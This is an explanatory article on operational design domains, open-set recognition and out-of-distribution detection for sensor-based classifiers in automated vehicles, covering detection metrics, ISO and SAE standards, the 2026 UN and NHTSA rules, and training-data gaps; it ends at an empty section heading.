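# Operational design domains and open-set recognition for sensor-based classifiers

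## Why a classifier needs stated limits

An operational design domain (ODD) is the specified list of conditions that engineers designed a system to operate in, such as road types, weather, times of day and speeds. Open-set recognition means correctly classifying objects of types seen in training while rejecting objects of other types. Out-of-distribution (OOD) detection is a broader term for flagging inputs that differ from the training data. All three exist because machine-learned classifiers normally assign a label to every input, even when their training doesn't support it.

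An operational design domain (ODD) sets out a system's limits in writing before the system is used, while open-set recognition and out-of-distribution (OOD) detection check each input for unfamiliarity as the system runs. Most of the examples involve automated vehicles, because a wrong label there can cause a crash, but the same reasoning applies to drones, ships, factory robots and any other system that acts on input from a camera, radar or radio receiver.

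### From a sensor reading to a label

A camera produces a grid of pixel values. A lidar, which measures distance with laser pulses, produces a cloud of points in space, and a radar produces echoes with a range and a speed. The classifier receives all of these as numbers. Layers of arithmetic, whose settings the developers have fitted to labelled examples, reduce the numbers to a set of features, and a last layer turns the features into one score per class. The class with the highest score becomes the label.

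Suppose the classes are car, cyclist and pedestrian, and the scores for some object come out at 6, 1 and 0. Classifiers commonly convert scores into probabilities with the softmax function, which raises the number e (about 2.718) to the power of each score and divides by the total:

P(car) = e⁶ / (e⁶ + e¹ + e⁰) = 403.4 / (403.4 + 2.7 + 1) ≈ 0.99

So the output is car, at about 99%. Cyclist gets 0.7% and pedestrian 0.2%.

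Now suppose the object is a sofa that has fallen off a trailer. It could also score 6, 1 and 0, because it is bulky, has flat sides and sits in a traffic lane, and so may well resemble a car more than a cyclist or pedestrian. The 99% means only that car is far more likely than cyclist or pedestrian *if the object is one of the three*. The three probabilities always add up to 1, which leaves no probability for "none of these".

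The softmax also discards the overall level of the scores. Subtracting 10 from each gives −4, −9 and −10 but leaves the probabilities unchanged. A network can therefore still report 99% when all three scores are unusually low, which might have been a sign that something is wrong.

A classifier of this kind is a closed-set classifier, which means it must assign every input to one of its training classes. This design assumes that the classes in use will match the classes in training. Li, Kang and colleagues (2025) point out in *Out-of-distribution detection in 3D applications* that objects which break this assumption may be misclassified or ignored. An object can be ignored because many object detectors have an extra output for "background", meaning parts of the scene with nothing of interest in them. A sofa assigned to that output is left off the list of obstacles. Adding a class called "other"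 is of limited help, because developers would have to fill it with examples, and nobody can collect examples of everything.

In *A Baseline for Detecting Misclassified and Out-of-Distribution Examples in Neural Networks* (2016), Dan Hendrycks and Kevin Gimpel concluded that a top softmax probability, such as this 99%, is a misleading guide to confidence when viewed in isolation. They had averaged it over inputs that networks had classified wrongly, and over inputs from outside the training distribution. They still used it as a baseline detector, because a probability that is far too high can still be slightly lower for sofas than for cars, and a detector needs only that difference.

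### The operational design domain

The usual definition of the ODD comes from *Taxonomy and Definitions for Terms Related to Driving Automation Systems* (2021), known as J3016, from SAE International, an association of engineers in the vehicle and aerospace industries. J3016 defines the ODD as the operating conditions under which a driving automation system, or one feature of it, is "specifically designed to function". These conditions include, among others, limits on environment, geography and time of day, and traffic or road characteristics that must be present or absent.

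J3016 sorts driving automation into levels from 0 to 5. At Level 3 and above, the system performs the whole driving task while engaged, and SAE calls it an automated driving system (ADS). Levels 1 to 4 have limited ODDs. Level 5 has an unlimited ODD, which would cover any road that a typically skilled human driver could reasonably manage.

One of SAE's examples is a vehicle that may run only on a particular military base, in daylight, and at no more than 25 miles per hour. These limits make up a single ODD, and the vehicle works as designed only while all of them hold. If it drives at 30 miles per hour, it is outside its ODD, even on the base at noon.

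An ODD exit occurs when conditions stop satisfying the ODD, and it triggers the fallback. At Level 3 the system prompts a person to take over, while at Level 4 it must be able to bring the vehicle to a stable stop by itself, for instance on the shoulder. SAE allows short lapses. A highway feature that needs visible lane lines may continue through a brief stretch of worn paint by using its map or the vehicle ahead, and prompt a person to take over only if the lines stay missing.

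The operational domain, unlike the ODD, is the set of conditions the system actually meets, planned or not. Fraunhofer's *Operational Design Domain*, an introduction from the German research organisation, gives the example of a Level 4 parking feature that is permitted to operate only on a fenced-off campus. If the car leaves the campus, its operational domain becomes a public street, but its ODD is still the campus. The system therefore has to keep measuring its surroundings and comparing them with the ODD, and it can make errors at either step. The ODD itself will also be incomplete, since according to ISO's *Road Vehicles* (2023), the international standard with a taxonomy for writing ODDs, no ODD covers every occurrence in practice.

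An ODD is also a declaration by the manufacturer, so it is weaker evidence of what a classifier can do than it may appear. SAE describes J3016 as a classification scheme that imposes no requirements, and notes that an ODD's limits sometimes reflect business considerations such as revenue. A daylight-only shuttle's classifier might work well at night, and the word "daylight" in its specification doesn't prove that it can handle low winter sun.

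### Fog, a sofa and a dirty lens

A car whose ODD covers divided highways in daylight and clear weather can face at least three kinds of problems, which need different remedies.

If dense fog rolls in, conditions are outside the operational design domain (ODD), even if everything on the road is still an ordinary car or truck. The system should then switch to its fallback.

A sofa may fall onto the road on a clear afternoon. The road type, light and weather all satisfy the operational design domain (ODD), but the sofa belongs to an unknown class, one that is absent from the training labels.

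Mud may cover part of the camera lens, so that the picture no longer resembles those in the training set even though the weather is fine and the vehicle ahead is a plain hatchback. J3016 lists two triggers for the fallback, an ODD exit and a system failure, and its examples of system failure include a broken camera and a broken radar. A camera with a smeared lens is neither clearly working nor clearly broken. ISO's standard covers the vehicle's internal state only in an annex, under the separate name "operational design conditions".

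The fog and the sofa can turn up separately or together:

| | Object of a known class | Object of an unknown class |
|---|---|---|
| **Conditions inside the ODD** | Car on a clear day | Sofa on a clear day |
| **Conditions outside the ODD** | Car in dense fog | Sofa in dense fog |

Because all four cells can occur, a check on one axis does not cover the other. A runtime monitor is a component that checks, during operation, whether another component's output can be relied on. A flawless monitor that tracks visibility, road type and time of day will always pass the sofa on a clear day. A flawless detector of unknown objects will pass the car in fog, because a car is a known class, even if the fog has cut the classifier's useful range to a few metres.

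The ODD can exclude the sofa with a clause such as "no debris on the road", so that encountering it counts as an ODD exit. This settles who is responsible, but it doesn't help the system detect the exit, because the system must still recognise that something on the road is debris.

The ODD may also include inputs that the classifier has not learned to recognize. *Out-of-Distribution Detection for Safety Assurance of AI and Autonomous Systems* (Hodge, Paterson and Habli, 2025) illustrates this with a traffic-sign detector for the European market. A Chinese sign lies outside the ODD. A rare European sign lies inside it, but so few training images contain the sign that the model may never have learned it. The model may also miss another sign inside the ODD because the developers tuned the training for the best overall score, which left a gap in what the model learned. In the last two cases,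 the specification covers the sign and the label exists, but the output deserves little trust. A safe system must therefore account for both whether an input is inside the ODD and whether it resembles the training data.

### Two kinds of shift, and several names for detecting them

Machine learning researchers describe these departures with probability distributions. The training data follow a joint distribution P(X, Y), where X is the sensor input and Y is the true class.

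In a *covariate shift*, the distribution of inputs, P(X), changes but the relation between an input and its correct label, P(Y|X), does not, so familiar types look different to the sensor. *Handling Out-of-Distribution Data* (Tamang, Bouadjenek and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of a classifier that has learned to identify dogs from photographs taken on grass and then meets a dog in a raincoat against a dark background, where the correct label is still "dog".

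In a *semantic shift*, the types of object change, as when a classifier for cats and dogs is shown a fox. Formal definitions of the shift differ. Tamang and colleagues define it as a change in P(Y|X), while Yang, Zhou and colleagues (2021), in *Generalized Out-of-Distribution Detection*, define it as a change in P(Y), the distribution of labels. Read literally, the second definition would also cover a town that has twice as many cyclists as the training data but no new classes of object. Yang and colleagues mean the arrival of new classes, however, and they ask researchers to ensure that familiar and unfamiliar test data share no labels.

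Fog and a dirty lens both produce covariate shift, while the sofa produces semantic shift. These terms don't separate fog from a dirty lens, although an engineer has to respond to fog with a fallback and to a dirty lens by cleaning it. The boundary between covariate and semantic shift is also unclear. Li and colleagues list a car with a large bullbar as an out-of-distribution input, separate from a kangaroo (a new class) and a change of weather. Whether such a car is a familiar class that looks different or a new class depends on who defined the labels.

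Several research communities have worked on detection under different names, often without much contact. Yang and colleagues sorted the names out, and *Generalized Out-of-Distribution Detection and Beyond in Vision Language Model Era* (2024) restates their scheme:

| Task | Departure to detect | Must it also classify familiar inputs? |
|---|---|---|
| Anomaly detection | Covariate or semantic shift | No |
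| Novelty detection | Semantic shift | No |
| Open-set recognition | Semantic shift | Yes |
| OOD detection | Mostly semantic shift | Usually |

Anomaly detection treats everything normal as a single class. A typical example is a factory camera that looks for scratched parts. Novelty detection looks for new types, often so that people can study them or add them to the training set. Open-set recognition is relevant to driving because it also requires the system to tell cars from cyclists while rejecting objects outside its known classes, such as a sofa.

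For classifiers, open-set recognition and OOD detection are nearly the same problem, but researchers study them differently. Open-set researchers usually split a single dataset by class, for example by training on six of the ten handwritten digits and holding back the other four as unknowns. OOD researchers usually train on all of one dataset and use other datasets as the unknowns. They also use extra training data more freely. Comparing results from the two fields therefore requires care, because telling a 7 from the digits 0 to 5 is a different task from telling a house number from a photograph of a frog.

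The main disagreement is over whether a detector should flag covariate shift. Developers want a classifier to keep recognising cars in drizzle, so the detector should not reject every wet car. But the classifier may fail badly in heavy rain, when a warning would be useful. Yang and colleagues propose that a detector should flag the inputs to which the model "cannot or does not want to generalize". For most image classifiers that means new classes, but for a medical or other high-risk system it may mean any visible departure from the training data. This rule is sensible, but whoever specifies the system must still decide how much rain the classifier should be expected to handle.

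### Thresholds, AUROC and FPR95

A detector normally gives each input a score, which can be computed in many ways. If a high score means "familiar", the system accepts inputs that score at or above an acceptance threshold and rejects the rest. Raising the threshold rejects more unfamiliar objects, such as sofas, but also more familiar ones, such as cars. No threshold avoids both errors unless every familiar object scores higher than every unfamiliar one.

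Researchers therefore use measures that don't depend on a single arbitrary setting. AUROC (the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve) is the probability that a randomly chosen familiar input scores higher than a randomly chosen unfamiliar one. Suppose four familiar objects score 0.9, 0.8, 0.6 and 0.4, and two unfamiliar ones score 0.7 and 0.3. The familiar object scores higher in six of the eight possible pairs, so the AUROC is 6/8, or 75%. Random scores would give 50% on average, and perfect separation would give 100%.

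FPR95 is the share of unfamiliar inputs that pass when the threshold is set so that 95% of familiar inputs pass. Suppose a test has 100 familiar objects and 50 unfamiliar ones. The tester lowers the threshold until 95 of the familiar objects pass. If 20 of the unfamiliar objects also pass, FPR95 is 20/50, or 40%. A lower FPR95 is better. *Enhancing The Reliability of Out-of-distribution Image Detection in Neural Networks* (2017) and *Enhancing Deep Neural Network Reliability with Refinement and Calibration* (2026) both define the measure this way.

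Unfortunately some papers compute it the other way round. They set the threshold so that the detector catches 95% of the unfamiliar inputs, and report the share of familiar inputs that it wrongly flags. *Robust Uncertainty Estimation for Classification of Maritime Objects* (2023) documents the confusion, including papers that cite one another and switch between the two versions without saying so. An invented example, with 100 familiar and 100 unfamiliar inputs, shows how much can hang on it:

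| | Detector A | Detector B |
|---|---|---|
| Scores of familiar inputs | 90 at 0.9, 10 at 0.2 | 100 at 0.9 |
| Scores of unfamiliar inputs | 100 at 0.5 | 90 at 0.5, 10 at 0.95 |
| AUROC | 90% | 90% |
| FPR95, usual version | 100% | 10% |
| FPR95, reversed version | 10% | 100% |

The two detectors have the same AUROC, but detector B does much better under the usual version of FPR95. To accept 95 familiar inputs, detector A needs a threshold below 0.5, which also lets in every unfamiliar input. Detector B lets in only the ten unfamiliar inputs that score 0.95. Under the reversed definition, detector A does better. Real scores are rarely this lopsided, but a reader who compares FPR95 figures across papers should first check which version each one uses.

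Neither AUROC nor FPR95 depends on how common unfamiliar objects are, and on a road they are rare. Suppose a vehicle meets 10,000 familiar objects and 5 unfamiliar ones, and its detector has an FPR95 of 40%. At the FPR95 threshold, the detector rejects 500 of the familiar objects. It accepts 2 of the unfamiliar objects and rejects the other 3, so only 3 of its 503 alarms are real. Braking at every alarm would endanger the traffic behind the vehicle, but lowering the threshold to reduce the alarms would make the detector accept more unfamiliar objects.

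## How operating conditions are written into standards and regulations

Engineers can adjust a detector's numerical threshold after too many false alarms, but an ODD is a written description that outsiders such as a city buying a shuttle service, an insurer or a regulator may have to rely on. SAE's definition names the kinds of condition an ODD should cover but provides no detailed vocabulary or format, so two manufacturers can both write "light rain" and mean quite different amounts of water.

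Standards bodies have worked since 2020 on a vocabulary and format for describing operational design domains (ODDs). Regulators have done less to standardize these descriptions. The drafts that led to the UN rules on automated driving of June 2026 required manufacturers to describe the ODD, but the drafting group put off agreeing on common terms for doing so.

### A shared vocabulary

The British Standards Institution (BSI) published PAS 1883, a taxonomy of operating conditions, in 2020. In the same year the Automated Vehicle Safety Consortium, an industry group, issued a best practice with its own framework and lexicon for describing ODDs. ISO published ISO 34503, which applies mainly to Level 3 and Level 4 systems, in August 2023. It used the British taxonomy and added a high-level format for writing definitions with it, according to ASAM, an association of carmakers, suppliers and research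 institutes that standardises data formats.

The taxonomy is a tree with three main branches. ISO's *Road Vehicles — Test scenarios for automated driving systems* (2022), the draft that ISO circulated for comment, divides them like this:

| Branch | What belongs there | Main headings |
|---|---|---|
| Scenery | Things with a fixed location | Zones; drivable area (type, geometry, lanes, signs, edges, surface); junctions; permanent and temporary structures |
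| Environmental conditions | Weather, air and data connections | Air temperature; wind, rain and snow; particles in the air; light; connectivity |
| Dynamic elements | Things that move | Traffic agents; the vehicle itself |

Some of the classifications are unintuitive at first. Mobile data coverage is an environmental condition, like snow, and a drawbridge is scenery because it stays in the same place even when it opens.

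A sofa on the carriageway is harder to place. The draft defines dynamic elements as all movable objects and actors, which would include the sofa, but the headings under that branch are for traffic agents (anyone who uses a road) and the vehicle itself. ISO lets users extend the tree, so a developer could add a heading for debris, but would then have to supply an objective way to measure it, as ISO requires for every attribute.

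Authors can choose how many levels of the standard's hierarchy to specify, but a less detailed ODD commits them to covering more conditions. An ODD that lists only "rainfall" includes every intensity of rain that the standard defines under that heading. If a system can handle only light rain, which the draft defines as under 2.5 millimetres an hour, its ODD has to state that limit.

The format lets an author include a condition, exclude it, or make it depend on another condition. In one example from ISO's draft, a system may drive at up to 70 km/h in dry weather and 40 km/h in rain. If rain starts while the vehicle is travelling at 60 km/h, the vehicle is outside its ODD until it slows to 40 km/h. A limit can also include a duration. Another of the draft's examples allows up to two minutes of heavy rain, so the vehicle would have to react only if the heavy rain lasted longer.

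An ODD leaves out what other road users do, so a situation can meet every condition in an ODD and still be very hard to drive. "Passenger cars" can be part of an ODD, but a passenger car that cuts in with two metres to spare belongs to a *scenario*, which ISO treats as a separate description for use in testing. Testers start from the ODD, add behaviour, and build test cases inside its boundary, across it and beyond it. A test beyond the boundary can check that the system does not switch on.

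### What ISO 34503 leaves out

ISO states in the scope of the published standard that it doesn't cover test procedures for ODD attributes or requirements for monitoring them.

The 2022 draft does have a clause on monitoring, so that exclusion needs qualifying. The system must know the values of its ODD attributes in near real time and compare them with the ODD. It should also foresee a boundary early enough to react. Besides the usual fallbacks, the system may continue in a reduced-capability mode. The draft doesn't specify how accurate the monitoring must be, how much delay is acceptable or which sensors qualify.

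Sensor accuracy affects how reliably a system can stay inside its ODD. Suppose the ODD allows rain below 2.5 mm/h and the vehicle's rain sensor is accurate to within 1 mm/h. A reading of 2.0 could then mean a true rate of 3.0. To be certain of staying inside the ODD, the system has to treat any reading of 1.5 or more as an exit. But rain of only 0.5 mm/h can also produce a reading of 1.5, so the system will sometimes register an exit in a drizzle that the ODD allows. ISO 34503 leaves this trade-off to the manufacturer. Engineers face the same one when they set the threshold for a detector of unfamiliar objects.

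### OpenODD and the machine-readable version

ISO's format has to be readable by people. ASAM's OpenODD is a language for expressing the same content in a form that software can process, using only attributes that can be measured and verified. The OpenODD concept paper describes a small core language that users can extend, with explicit units and metres per second as the default for speed.

Most of the intended uses are in development and testing. With a machine-readable ODD, an engineer can check automatically whether a simulated scenario or a recorded drive lies inside the ODD, which parts of the ODD the tests have not reached, and what changed between two versions. ASAM also lists developers' need for clear criteria for detecting, while the vehicle is driving, that it is unintentionally leaving its ODD, which bears directly on the gap in ISO 34503. A precise file helps by specifying the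 values the vehicle has to compare, but it does not improve the sensor that supplies them.

ASAM requires each attribute in the taxonomy to be either inside or outside the ODD, though it notes, with reference to PAS 1883, that no list of attributes can be exhaustive. Listing hundreds of attributes for every system would be tedious, so a description needs a default for those it doesn't mention. A permissive default treats unmentioned attributes as inside the ODD, and a restrictive default treats them as outside.

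If an ODD doesn't mention snow, a permissive default allows the vehicle to drive in a blizzard, while a restrictive default forbids driving in any snow. A restrictive ODD must also list many harmless things, such as passenger cars, because otherwise the system may drive only on roads without them. Software can apply either default only to attributes that somebody has named, so it never checks for an object that is missing from the taxonomy.

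### An ODD for a motorway system

Here is a short ODD for an imaginary system that drives on motorways by day. The notation is invented too, and simpler than a real language would be:

```
default: permissive
include   road_type   = motorway
include   rainfall    < 2.5 mm/h
exclude   snowfall    > 0 mm/h
include   visibility  >= 200 m
include   light       >= 1000 lux
if rainfall = 0:   speed <= 110 km/h
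if rainfall > 0:   speed <= 80 km/h
```

All the lines must hold at once. A thousand lux is roughly the light of an overcast day, so the system stops working some time before dark. Now take three situations, none of them with snow:

| | Bright afternoon | Steady drizzle | Short shower |
|---|---|---|---|
| Road | Motorway | Motorway | Motorway |
| Speed | 105 km/h | 95 km/h | 75 km/h |
| Rainfall | None | 1 mm/h | 0.5 mm in three minutes, dry before and after |
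| Visibility | 5,000 m | 1,500 m | 400 m |
| Light | 30,000 lux | 8,000 lux | 3,000 lux |
| **Result** | **Inside** | **Outside** | **Undecided** |

The bright afternoon meets every condition. In the drizzle, the rain is light enough and 95 km/h would be allowed on a dry day, but the last line caps the speed at 80 km/h whenever it rains. The vehicle can return to its ODD by slowing down, so it doesn't need to stop or call for a driver.

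An ODD that limits rainfall to 2.5 mm/h is ambiguous if it doesn't state the period over which to average. A shower that drops 0.5 mm of rain in three minutes falls at 10 mm/h, four times the limit, but the average over an hour with no other rain is 0.5 mm/h. Two engineers could program the check differently, and both could defend their choice from the text. Adding "averaged over one minute" would put the shower outside the ODD.

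The visibility line has a similar gap, because it doesn't specify whose visibility it means. A weather station beside the road may report 400 metres while spray from a lorry limits the car's camera to 50 metres.

Even when an ODD's boundary is clearly defined, a car can reach it before a person has time to take over. At 110 km/h, a car travels about 306 metres in the ten seconds a person might need, but this ODD permits that speed with only 200 metres of visibility. A car that first detects a broken-down lorry or a flooded lane at 200 metres would then reach it before the handover is complete. The ODD's author could lower the speed limit in poor visibility to 72 km/h, at which the car takes exactly ten seconds to travel 200 metres, or require the system to slow down and stop without help.

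### The UN rules of June 2026

On 24 June 2026 the World Forum for Harmonization of Vehicle Regulations, the UN body in which governments agree on common vehicle rules, adopted two closely related texts. UN Regulation No. 185 belongs to a 1958 agreement under which countries recognise one another's vehicle approvals. Global Technical Regulation No. 26 (GTR 26) belongs to a 1998 agreement that also includes countries, such as the United States, where manufacturers certify their own vehicles. The United States, China, Japan and Europe voted in favour, according to *AV Framework Updates and Request for Comments on Interim Guidance* (2026), a notice from the US vehicle safety regulator, the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA).

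Both texts needed further steps after the vote to become binding. In a legal notice of 30 July, the United Nations (2026) gave the parties to the 1958 agreement six months to object to Regulation No. 185. Unless more than a fifth of them object, it will be considered adopted and enter into force at the end of January 2027. GTR 26 will take longer. According to NHTSA's *Notice and Request for Comment* (2026), each party is expected to start a national process to adopt some or all of it into domestic law, and a party that decides it can't must explain why in writing.

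The co-chair of the group drafting the UN texts on automated driving systems told the World Forum in March 2026 that the texts rely less on strict pass/fail tests than on the manufacturer's safety management, its safety case, and monitoring of vehicles in service. A safety case is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is free of unreasonable risk. The minutes appear in *Automated Driving Systems : Proposal for a new UN Regulation* (2026) on GlobalAutoRegs, a website that tracks vehicle rules.

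This argument must cover the ODD, among other things. According to the law firm Sidley's summary, the draft GTR required manufacturers to describe geographic limits, road types and conditions, speed limits, weather, lighting, and other road users and traffic. This list is close to ISO's three branches, with geography stated explicitly. In its comments, the American Association of Motor Vehicle Administrators (AAMVA, 2026) read the draft the same way and added that manufacturers had to define the operational scenarios the system is designed to handle.

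The draft had rules for handing control to a person when a system can't continue. The system had to keep assessing whether that person was awake and correctly seated before it began the handover. The Alliance for Automotive Innovation (2026), which represents carmakers, suppliers and developers of automated vehicles, supported the principle but objected that the draft didn't define "awake" or "correctly seated" clearly enough for everyone to apply them the same way. The fallback wording was still changing in May 2026, when the drafting group proposed replacing "minimal risk manoeuvre" with "fallback to a mitigated risk condition" in one annex. The final changes to Regulation No. 185 before the vote included amendments to the fallback requirements.

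The drafters also discussed which objects a system has to recognise. An expert from the organisation Sentient Futures proposed adding animals to the definition of "other road user". The minutes in GlobalAutoRegs' *Information on the amendments introduced in the draft* (2026) record the reply that an annex already listed animal behaviours in as much detail as those of pedestrians and cyclists. Some experts wondered whether a system would then have to respond to insects. They agreed to revisit the question in July. The people training the classifier need an answer because the definition affects which types of object need labels.

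In May 2026 the drafting group listed topics that the original versions of the two texts did not address, including "ODD description taxonomy", remote assistance and connectivity, according to GlobalAutoRegs. A guidance document that accompanies the rules explains how to define an ODD but creates no new obligations. The group has since asked for a mandate to amend both texts, with intermediate drafts due by January 2028 and final drafts by January 2029, according to GlobalAutoRegs. Any common UN taxonomy for ODDs may therefore be years away.

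Until then, governments can add their own detail. China's representative told the working party in January 2026 that Chinese national rules would build on the draft GTR with additional and more detailed provisions. *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2022/1426* (2022) already sets separate EU approval rules for fully automated vehicles.

### The United States in 2026

Manufacturers certify that their vehicles meet the federal safety standards, and NHTSA doesn't approve vehicles before sale. The law requires the standards to be objective, with tests that manufacturers can use to check compliance. An ODD is hard to fit into this system because it is a document about where a car is supposed to work, rather than something a tester can measure, such as stopping distance.

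NHTSA's *ADS-Equipped Vehicle Safety, Transparency, and Evaluation Program* (2025), known as AV STEP, proposed a voluntary national framework for evaluating and overseeing vehicles with automated driving systems. NHTSA withdrew the proposal on 25 June 2026, the day after the UN vote, according to the law firm Venable's newsletter *The On-Ramp* (2026). In the withdrawal notice, NHTSA cited its own re-evaluation, the comments it had received and its progress on other initiatives.

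In March 2026, NHTSA announced that it was starting work on one of those initiatives, a mandatory standard setting performance requirements for automated driving systems. The agenda entry, quoted in Sidley's *The Department of Transportation’s 2026 Regulatory Agenda* (2026), describes objective and repeatable tests of what it calls behavioural competencies. The tests would address, among other things, the "operational areas" in which the system would be the vehicle's only driver, which correspond to the ODD or at least its geographic part. But in July the rule was still at the pre-rule stage, with no proposed text, and Sidley doubts that NHTSA will finish it under the current administration. The Alliance points out that NHTSA wrote in the AV STEP proposal that the data, methods and metrics for such standards didn't exist yet.

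NHTSA limits where some vehicles operate. A manufacturer needs an exemption to sell or commercially deploy a vehicle that doesn't meet a federal standard, perhaps because it has no steering wheel, and NHTSA can attach conditions to the exemption. It used to do so rarely, and when it did, it applied a single set of terms for the vehicle's whole life. Fixed terms worked badly for automated vehicles, because a service may begin at low speed in one small area and later cover much more.

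Since June 2025, NHTSA has paired exemptions, which can make vehicles subject to continuing oversight, with separate operational authorisations that set out what the vehicles may do for now. The manufacturer can ask for wider permissions as the system improves, and NHTSA can change the terms when a safety problem comes up. NHTSA can therefore limit exempted vehicles to part of the ODD that the manufacturer designed.

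### Who should set the limits?

The industry treats the ODD as part of the system's design. ISO's draft treats it the same way and leaves the boundary to the manufacturer's discretion. The Alliance for Automotive Innovation accepts that manufacturers should state the conditions clearly, but it sees no benefit in regulators demanding more detail than ISO 34503 already does. It argues mainly that manufacturers already have good reason to be precise, because a loosely defined ODD covers more situations and they have to validate the system in all of them.

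Under ISO's rule that a broad heading includes everything beneath it, a manufacturer that lists "rainfall" as an operating condition has also included cloudbursts. Broad wording can therefore require more testing, but only if an outsider checks the tests against the text. ISO 34503 is voluntary, so a company can avoid much of the validation work by writing "suitable weather" in its own format, testing in drizzle, and calling any heavier rain unsuitable after a crash.

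The Alliance has a stronger argument about changes to ODDs. Developers revise their ODDs often, and requiring full recertification for every small adjustment would discourage improvements, including ones that narrow the ODD after an incident. NHTSA's operational authorisations are meant to avoid that problem for exempted vehicles. The Alliance also argues that no government currently has the technical capacity to assess safety cases in the depth proposed in the draft GTR. If that's right, it is a reason not to have regulators set the limits themselves. An official who wanted to change the 2.5 mm/h limit would need to know how the cameras and the classifier perform in rain, and the manufacturer holds most of that evidence.

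This objection applies much less to requiring descriptions that people can compare. AAMVA's members are the officials who run vehicle registration and driver licensing in US states and Canadian provinces, and they have to deal with many manufacturers. AAMVA wants a clear structure for ODDs to become standard in US rules, and public disclosure when operating experience leads a manufacturer to change one. It also suggests a graduated response to vehicles that repeatedly operate outside their ODD, from a notice to the manufacturer up to temporary restrictions. Comparable descriptions would also help road operators. ASAM's list of uses includes a road operator warning vehicles before they choose a route that would probably take them outside their ODD. The operator can do this only if it can read each manufacturer's file.

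The Alliance and AAMVA are closer than the tone of their comments suggests. The Alliance considers ISO 34503 sufficient, and AAMVA wants a standard structure. A rule that only required manufacturers to use ISO 34503 would give AAMVA most of the structure it asks for without changing any boundary a manufacturer has chosen. They would still disagree about enforcement, because the Alliance opposes review before deployment and AAMVA supports it.

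Enforcement also depends on knowing whether a vehicle was inside its ODD at a given moment. AAMVA suggests that regulators consider a standard signal to show that a system is engaged and within its approved ODD. The marker lamps in a separate UN draft would show other road users only that the system is driving. AAMVA has also recommended that NHTSA add a field to its crash reports for whether the system was inside or outside its ODD. The person filling in the report would have to guess the answer for a case like the imaginary motorway system in a three-minute shower.

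## From described conditions to training data

Even if the person filling in that crash report has a good rain gauge and can show that the vehicle was inside its ODD, the classifier may have trained on hardly any images like the scene in front of it. Engineers have to turn the ODD's words and limits, such as "motorway" and "2.5 mm/h", into training data, which consists of arrays of numbers that particular cameras recorded on particular days. These data can leave out much of what the ODD covers.

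### Inside the ODD but outside what the model learned

Hodge and colleagues draw the problem as a set of regions. W is everything the system could meet in the real world, and C, a part of W, is the ODD. M is what the model has learned, which approximates C without filling it. M also has holes in it, which they label B. The signs from their European traffic-sign example fall into these regions as follows:

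| Region | Example | Cause | Possible remedy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Inside M, outside B | A common European sign | None | None needed |
| Inside C, outside M | A rare European sign | Too little data, or faulty data | Collect more images or correct the labels |
| Inside B | A European sign that the model failed to learn | Too little learning, or faulty learning | Change the model or its training |
| Outside C | A Chinese sign | The designers excluded it | Detect the ODD exit and use the fallback |

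A monitor that only compares conditions with the ODD treats the first three rows alike, and widening the ODD would not help. At SAE's Level 5, the ODD covers all of W, so the case in the last row can no longer occur, but the cases of the rare sign and the unlearned sign still can.

Part of the gap between C and M comes from how developers collect data. Hodge and colleagues point out that some data are too expensive or dangerous to gather, and the dangerous situations often matter most. Faults inside the vehicle can also put an ordinary input outside M. If one software module reports the air temperature in Fahrenheit and the next expects Celsius, the second module reads a 30°C afternoon as 86°C.

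M has a clear boundary in theory, but nobody can draw it for a real image classifier. *Unifying Runtime Monitoring Approaches for Safety-Critical Machine Learning* (2026), which deals with landing aircraft by camera, gives a reason that is awkward for anyone writing an ODD: in most cases, engineers use machine learning because they can't fully specify the domain. If they could describe every runway image in words and numbers, they could program the recogniser by hand.

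### What engineers in the car industry found hard

For *Setting AI in context* (2022), Heyn, Subbiah and colleagues interviewed 13 people involved in automated driving functions that use machine learning. Seven worked for suppliers in Sweden and the United States, and four for carmakers in Sweden, China and Japan. The other two came from a Japanese research company and the Swedish Transport Administration. Each interview took about an hour. Four of the interviewees later formed a focus group and voted on the difficulties the researchers had extracted. The published list contains those that won a majority.

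All 13 interviewees accepted SAE's definition of the ODD but complained that ODDs had no standard format. They disagreed about how to develop an ODD. One interviewee started with a use case, explored where it would occur, and wrote the ODD from the findings. Another started with an ODD, derived use cases from it, and adjusted the two "back and forth" until they matched.

Several of the difficulties arise because one group lacks knowledge that another has. Developers of perception functions often had no part in defining the conditions those functions would face. Requirements contained unmarked assumptions, for instance that some measured quantity changes linearly, so later readers could not tell them from facts. Phrases such as "in good weather conditions" had no agreed meaning. Interviewees also knew of no good practice for determining whether a running system was still within its intended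 conditions.

The choice of training data can make these problems worse without anyone noticing. Heyn and colleagues observe that selecting datasets limits a model to the conditions those datasets represent, often implicitly. A team that trains only on recordings from a single summer has in effect defined a second ODD that excludes snow, and may not have told the people who wrote the official ODD.

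Thirteen interviews, more than half of them at suppliers, can't show how common these problems are. They also predate ISO 34503, which addresses much of the complaint about format. But teams can use a standard format and still leave function developers out of the meeting or fail to label their assumptions. Interviewees also described teams that were too cautious. Unsure of the real conditions, these teams began with a needlessly narrow ODD and widened it only after proving safety in small steps.

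### The same night for two sets of sensors

Agreement on words would still leave the sensors. Eichenseer, Sarkar and Shakeri (2024), in *A Systematic Methodology for Specifying the Operational Design Domain of Automated Vehicles*, work through an example based on the UN regulation for automated lane keeping, which allows speeds up to 130 km/h. From the regulation they derive a requirement that a vehicle at that speed must detect what is ahead from at least 150 metres. They then simulated a village road, once in full sun and once at night without any light source, and measured the greatest detection range of two sensor setups:

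| Sensors | Day | Night |
|---|---|---|
| Camera | 204.8 m | 135.0 m |
| Camera and lidar | 204.8 m | 193.4 m |

At night, the camera's range is 15 metres less than the regulation requires at 130 km/h, while the setup with a lidar exceeds the requirement by 43 metres. Night driving at that speed therefore has to be outside the camera-only car's ODD but can be inside the lidar-equipped car's, even on the same road. Eichenseer and colleagues bar the camera-only car from operating at night at any speed the regulation permits, which is up to 130 km/h. This looks stricter than necessary, because the regulation ties the required range to speed, so a lower speed limit at night might have been enough.

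These simulated figures for one scene measure how far the sensors reach. Whether a classifier would correctly label an object at 193 metres depends on whether it trained on lidar returns from that far away. In the studies that Eichenseer and colleagues collect, fog affects range and accuracy, rain also affects sensitivity, and lighting also affects response time. Cameras from two manufacturers can respond differently to the same sun glare, so a dataset recorded with one camera is imperfect evidence about another, even if every condition in the ODD is the same.

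### An ODD for the learned component

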